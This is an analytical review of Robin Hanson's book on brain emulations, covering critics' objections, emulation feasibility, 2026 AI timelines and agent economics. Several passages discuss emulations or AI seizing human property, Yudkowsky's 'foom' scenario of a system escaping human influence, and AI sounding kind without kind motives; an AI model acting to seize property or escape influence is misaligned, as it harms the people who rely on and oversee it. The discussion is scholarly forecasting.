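Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, thought the book had neglected this question. In *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* (Scientific American, 2016), he warned that emulations might not be conscious, in which case a world that replaced humans with them would lose what makes life worth living. If they all lived in a few giant cities, a few large bombs could kill them. He also expected ems to find a way to take humans' income. He saw a case for holding off on research that leads to emulation, but acknowledged that neuroscience and brain imaging have other uses whose near-term benefits probably outweigh the risk.

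In reply to Baum's 2017 review, Hanson argued that less intelligent people have usually kept their wealth, often a great deal of it, and that retirees today keep theirs despite having less power than workers. Caplan had already raised a difficulty for this argument in his own review, calculating that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance in a single human year would be about 40 percent. That implies about a hundred em generations a year, but 25-year generations at Hanson's typical em speed would give 40 generations and an 18 percent chance. The 0.5 percent is only an illustration, but humans would need protection that lasted for far more generations than modern retirement has existed. Hanson said he had offered "a reasonable hope" and could guarantee little.

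Baum also called the book's support for ems "tenuous at best and quite possibly dangerous." Hanson answered that he had tried not to take much of a position on the overall value of the em world, and he told Paula Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, "I'm not advocating for this world." But Baum had good reason to read the book as favorable. In his chapter summaries, Hanson writes that the em world does well by the standards people usually apply to distant futures, and he recommends speeding up research on models of brain cells.

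### How far to trust the details

Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. Many of the details could still be right, and his dispute with Caplan shows roughly how many depend on a single assumption. Caplan first guessed that if employers copied docile people and enslaved them, at least 90 percent of the details were wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan picked out 23 statements and judged the book about 80 percent wrong.

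In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four of the 23 statements as misread, impossible to judge or disputes over a word. Of the other 19, Caplan accepted 7 and rejected 12, 6 of them because he believed ems would be like robots. By Caplan's judgments, 13 of the 19 hold if ems have ordinary human personalities, and 7 if they don't. Someone who thought the two equally likely would expect about 10 to hold. This is a small sample judged by one critic, and the estimate applies only if emulation arrives in the form Hanson assumes.

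Other details depend on longer chains of assumptions. Baum's fear that a few bombs could wipe out the ems depends on their living in a few dense cities. Those cities depend largely on ems running at high speeds, which requires cheap energy and cooling. The prediction that ems would use short-lived copies, called spurs, is more certain because it requires little more than cheap copying and workers willing to be copied for an hour.

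The forecasts about personality are much less secure. Hanson expects ems to be religious and married more often than people today, because both traits are associated with higher productivity. But a weak tendency across millions of workers is poor evidence about the few hundred people whom employers would choose to copy. Copies of a handful of very productive atheists could make up a large share of the em population.

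## Whether brain emulations or other AI would come first

Hanson's predictions about em wages, spurs and clans all assume that emulation will work before other software can do most human jobs. In 2016 he expected this mainly because emulation needs no theory of how the mind works, and because ordinary AI, which engineers write or train instead of copying from a brain, seemed to him to be improving very slowly. By late 2026 the evidence strongly favored the view that ordinary AI will match human workers before emulation works.

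### Why Hanson expected emulation first

In Horgan's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compares emulation to moving a program from an old computer to a new one. Engineers can do this without understanding the program. They write an emulator, which lets the new machine carry out the old machine's instructions, and run the program unchanged. A processor has a limited set of instructions, however long the program is. The same approach would work for a brain if it has a manageable number of cell types, even if they are arranged in a very complicated pattern.

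According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, the computers, scanners and cell models needed for ems would all become available later this century. Hanson guessed that ems would take roughly a century, but he cared more about whether ems or other AI would come first than about the date. He thought ems would arrive before ordinary AI reached human level, even if they took many centuries.

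That confidence came largely from an informal survey. Hanson had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, and at a conference in 2012 he estimated that the field had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability in twenty years. He reports in *AI Progress Estimate* that a few other veterans roughly agreed and had noticed no acceleration. He kept asking researchers about their own subfields until 2017, and AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists answers from 14 named people. Melanie Mitchell put progress in analogical reasoning at 5 percent, Claire Cardie put language processing at 20 percent, and Aaron Dollar put robotic grasping at under 1 percent. Boi Faltings said programs for solving constraint problems had passed human ability twenty years earlier.

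An AI subfield that moves 10 percent of the way to human-level ability in 20 years would need 200 years to get all the way there at the same pace, and one that moves 5 percent would need 400. Hanson concluded in *The Age of Em* that half of AI's subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human level. Broadly capable AI would take even longer, because it probably needs human-level ability in most subfields.

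The result depends heavily on who is asked. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* uses the same method to get 372 years from Hanson's respondents but 36 years from a larger 2016 survey of AI researchers. Among respondents to the larger survey with at least 20 years in their subfield, the figure is 142 years, so Hanson's preference for veterans explains part of the gap.

The method also assumes a constant pace. If a subfield has covered 10 percent of the distance in 20 years, the other 90 percent would take 180 years at that rate, but only about 38 years if the rate now doubled every decade. Hanson's later respondents, David Kelley (big data), Henry Kautz (language) and Jeff Legault (robotics), all reported in 2015 and 2016 that progress had sped up within the previous five years.

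### Can anyone emulate a brain?

Richard Jones (2016), in *The Utopia of the Machines*, argued that Hanson was too optimistic about emulation as well as too skeptical about AI. Jones, a physicist, pointed out that one can simulate a computer chip as ones and zeros, ignoring its atoms, because engineers designed it to keep the two levels separate. Nobody designed the brain, so he saw no reason to expect such a separation. He thought the brain's basic unit of computation was the molecule, which would make estimates based on counting neurons wrong by several orders of magnitude. Learning also physically changes the brain, so an em that could learn a new job would need a molecularly accurate model of those changes as well as a snapshot of the brain.

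A reader of Jones's review gave an example of how much the level of detail matters. An emulator that models the circuits of the early video game *Pong* needs a 3-gigahertz processor to produce just 5 to 10 frames a second, while one that reproduced only the game's rules would need almost no computing power.

Hanson answered in *Reply to Jones on Ems* that evolution does produce separate parts with distinct functions, such as lungs and muscles. He argued that a system that processes signals has to shield them from most of what its molecules are doing, or the signals would get lost, so emulating it only requires copying how each part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. He cited the 200,000 people with artificial ears, which work without modeling the ear's molecules. He also said that most people who think ems are possible expect scans to record a lot of chemistry.

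Artificial ears are good evidence that engineers can replace a part whose job they understand. They are weaker evidence that engineers can replace the parts that store what a person has learned, which is what an employer would pay for. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) treat which biological details matter as a central, unresolved question. They think researchers can answer it only by building and testing models of small animals.

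The table shows the state of that work in autumn 2025, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe it. The neuron counts are approximate. A connectome is a map of a nervous system's cells and their connections.

| Animal | Neurons | Mapping | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete connectomes | Basic behaviors in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete connectomes of a female brain and of a male brain and nerve cord | Neural responses involved in feeding and grooming |
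| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged several times, with tracing and checking under way | Control of eye position, and swimming in response to moving scenery |
| Mouse | 70 to 100 million | One cubic millimeter, with 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections | Pieces of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimeter, with 16,000 cells, 104 of them fully checked | Only feasibility tests near human scale, with simplified cells |

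The cubic millimeter of human tissue is less than a millionth of a brain. The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first roundworm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Even at $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

Modeling the neurons may be harder than mapping their connections. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, and physical limits make this unlikely in mammals for the foreseeable future. Researchers would therefore have to infer how each human neuron behaves from its structure and chemistry, which they cannot yet do even in small animals. Most models also leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond. Jones was right that a wiring diagram is not enough, but it is not yet known whether an emulation would have to simulate molecules.

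### How ordinary AI got ahead

Some critics expected brain research to help ordinary AI before it produced an em. Suppose neuroscientists discovered how one circuit learns from a few examples. AI engineers could use that discovery at once, while an emulation would still need every other circuit and a complete scan. Hanson replied that learning from a brain would be very hard, like learning from another programmer's tangled code in machine-readable form. He doubted that studying brains could speed up AI progress by even a factor of two.

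Others thought ems would build better AI almost as soon as they existed, which would make an age of em too short to matter. Hanson replied that if human-level AI was three centuries away, the economy would double about 20 times before it arrived. If ems appeared halfway, ten doublings would be left. These might take only ten months in an em economy, but typical ems would experience them as at least ten centuries.

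The critics imagined a million ems, each 100 times as good as an average AI researcher and running a million times faster than a human. They would supply 100 billion times as much research effort as a thousand ordinary researchers, enough to do three centuries of work in a tenth of a second. Hanson replied that research has diminishing returns, and that in some measured cases progress grows only with the square root of effort. But even by that rule, three centuries of work would take only about eight hours. His stronger reply was that a million ems at that speed would cost as much as a trillion human-speed ems, so the em economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them.

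Ordinary AI got ahead without either kind of help. Engineers trained large neural networks on huge amounts of data, using little detailed knowledge of real brains. AI now helps work on emulation through software that traces neurons in brain images, which has cut some important errors at least tenfold.

Expectations changed quickly in 2026. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, needed another decade. Wiblin was finishing an explanation of why people's forecasts were moving later when "everything changed." In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 50 percent chance that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 25 percent chance by 2027.

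Jason Furman once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, whose staff of about 35, from recent graduates to senior academics, advised the president and wrote public reports. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of that work. In October 2026 he said he would reluctantly choose today's AI systems over 20 staff members who had doctorates or would go on to earn them. Many of his former colleagues reacted badly, and nobody has run the council this way. But he knows the work well, and it is the kind of expert analysis that Hanson's survey put far in the future.

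Furman's ten remaining people also illustrate why the economy may change more slowly than the technology. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来* ("AI and Our Economic Future"), compares production to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. If AI instantly does eight hours of a ten-hour project, the two remaining human hours still limit output to five times its old level. Jones says AI has already made software engineers more productive, but he expects the effect on the whole economy to take decades. If AI eventually does almost all the remaining tasks, he thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year. At 5 percent, output doubles in about 14 years, compared with about a month in Hanson's em economy.

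These developments have made Hanson's timetable for AI out of date, along with his main argument for expecting emulation first. AI did not take centuries to become useful in skilled office work, while the best brain models still reproduce only parts of the behavior of worms, flies and young fish. Emulation could now come first only if ordinary AI stalled for decades. If ems arrive, they will probably enter an economy that AI has already transformed, so the book is no longer a good guide to how the transition would begin.

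### Hanson's confidence after the book

In The Age of Em (2016), Hanson gave at least a 5 percent chance that his analysis would usefully inform the future. About three years later he raised this to 80 percent and offered to bet on it at even odds. He thought computers had been taking jobs from humans mainly because hardware kept improving while human brains stayed the same. Ems would run on the same hardware, so they could take back many of those jobs. Even if ems earned only 10 percent of world income, he thought the book would still be relevant.

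This argument could hold even if Hanson's timetable is wrong and other AI comes first, but only if ems are cheap enough to compete. An em has to run a whole brain to draft a contract, while ordinary AI needs only the computing that the task takes. Ems would keep an advantage only in work that AI still did badly or at great expense.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson still put human-level AI at least a century away, thought the current boom looked like earlier ones, and considered it too early for most work on AI risk. He asked listeners to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. They would have known too little to help, and their resources would have done more good later. This argument is reasonable if AI is centuries away. But Hanson accepted that people should start building a research field shortly before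 they need it, so his reasoning supports starting now if the timetable is shorter. These statements all date from before AI systems could do work like that of Furman's staff, so they are poor evidence of what he thinks today.

### What the order changes

If ems came first, the first machines able to do most jobs would have human memories, feelings and loyalties. An AI system trained on human writing can sound like a person without having a person's mind, so its kind words are weak evidence of kind motives. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model would probably produce an invented but plausible answer, while a true emulation would recall the event or say it could not remember.

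Some researchers hope that emulation would make it easier to give machines human values. Emulations would have human motives, which are not always good, since people also seize power and property. But historians, psychologists and courts have long experience with human motives, and much less is known about what an AI system would do in a situation unlike its training.

Hanson was less worried about this difference. Economists study the "agency problem", in which someone acting for another person has different interests, such as a manager who spends shareholders' money on a private jet. Hanson told AI Impacts that nothing in this research suggests the problem gets worse when the agent is smarter. But the agents in these studies are human, and even a brilliant manager needs colleagues, fears prison and cannot copy herself. Only some AI systems would have all these limits, and even ems could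 copy themselves.

### Gradual progress or one system pulling ahead

Hanson expects AI to advance through many small improvements made by many teams. He told AI Impacts that the main question is how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in large jumps. Citations are one measure of this, and in every academic field the most cited papers receive only a small fraction of them. The best locomotives have improved in a similar way since about 1800, with a few visible jumps that add up to a small part of the total improvement. He also thinks intelligence consists mostly of many specialized tools, so no single discovery would supply all of it.

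The lumpiness of AI progress affects how much warning people would get. If human-level AI required one discovery, and the average wait was two centuries, the chance of making it in any given year, including the next, would be 0.5 percent. If it required thousands of small steps, and researchers had taken decades to complete half of them, the chance of finishing within five years would be tiny.

The opposing argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used to write on the same blog as Hanson. In his "foom" scenario, one AI system improves so fast that nobody can influence the process once it starts. People who expect this reply that the evidence from citations and locomotives reflects research by humans, whose abilities hardly changed. Once an AI system does the research, each improvement can speed up the next. A one-month lead matters little when an important advance takes years, but it could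 be decisive if abilities doubled every month.

*One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole 2026) reports that Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist who leads research at Anthropic, warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. Such an explosion would contradict Hanson's expectation of a long, slow advance, but many companies could share in it. So far Hanson has done better on how widely AI ability would spread than on timing, since several companies sell AI systems of similar ability. But this is not a strong test of the foom scenario, which concerns what happens after AI takes over the research.

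### Which arguments apply to AI agents

Hanson's basic wage argument requires a worker that companies can copy cheaply, such as an AI agent. If rival companies sell equally good agents, the price of the agents' work should fall toward the cost of computing, and so should human pay for the same tasks. However, an em could do every task that the person it was copied from could, while an AI agent may do only some of them, so people could still earn good wages from the rest.

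The argument is also simpler in one respect, because an AI agent, unlike Hanson's contract lawyer, does not have to agree to be copied. There is therefore no minimum acceptable wage to stop the price from falling. But a company without close rivals could still charge far more than the cost of computing.

An agent that a user starts for one task and then deletes closely resembles a spur. Using short-lived copies saves much less than it would with ems, though, because an AI agent never needs the rest that made Hanson's long-lived ems expensive. Working in parallel is still useful, and whatever a copy learns is still lost unless someone saves it. Hanson predicted that a few clans would do most of the work, and many customers can similarly use copies of the same few AI models. An employer can judge a new copy by the record of earlier ones, as with ems.

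Signal delays would affect any fast minds that communicate, so AI agents that constantly exchange messages would also benefit from running on hardware that is close together. But they don't need virtual homes or offices, so their data centers would lack the social life of a city.

Much of the rest of the book depends on ems having human minds. Hanson's predictions about marriage, religion, friendship, swearing and retirement all start from research on people. So does his reply to Caplan that productive workers need rest and respond badly to threats. He predicts that ems would trust their own clans because people tend to trust those who resemble them, but two copies of an AI model would not necessarily trust each other.

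Hanson's advice to people who might lose their jobs does not depend on emulation. He has proposed splitting ordinary investments into two claims, one that pays only if machines take most jobs within a short period and one that pays only if they do not. Suppose a share in a large fund costs $100 and buyers think there is a 10 percent chance that machines will take most jobs that quickly. A worker might pay about $10 for the first claim and would own the whole $100 share if that happened. An investor would pay about $90 for the other claim.

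This insurance works only if human property remains safe. Ems would have their own property to protect, but if AI agents owned nothing, human owners would have to depend on the agents' training and on the companies and governments that control them.
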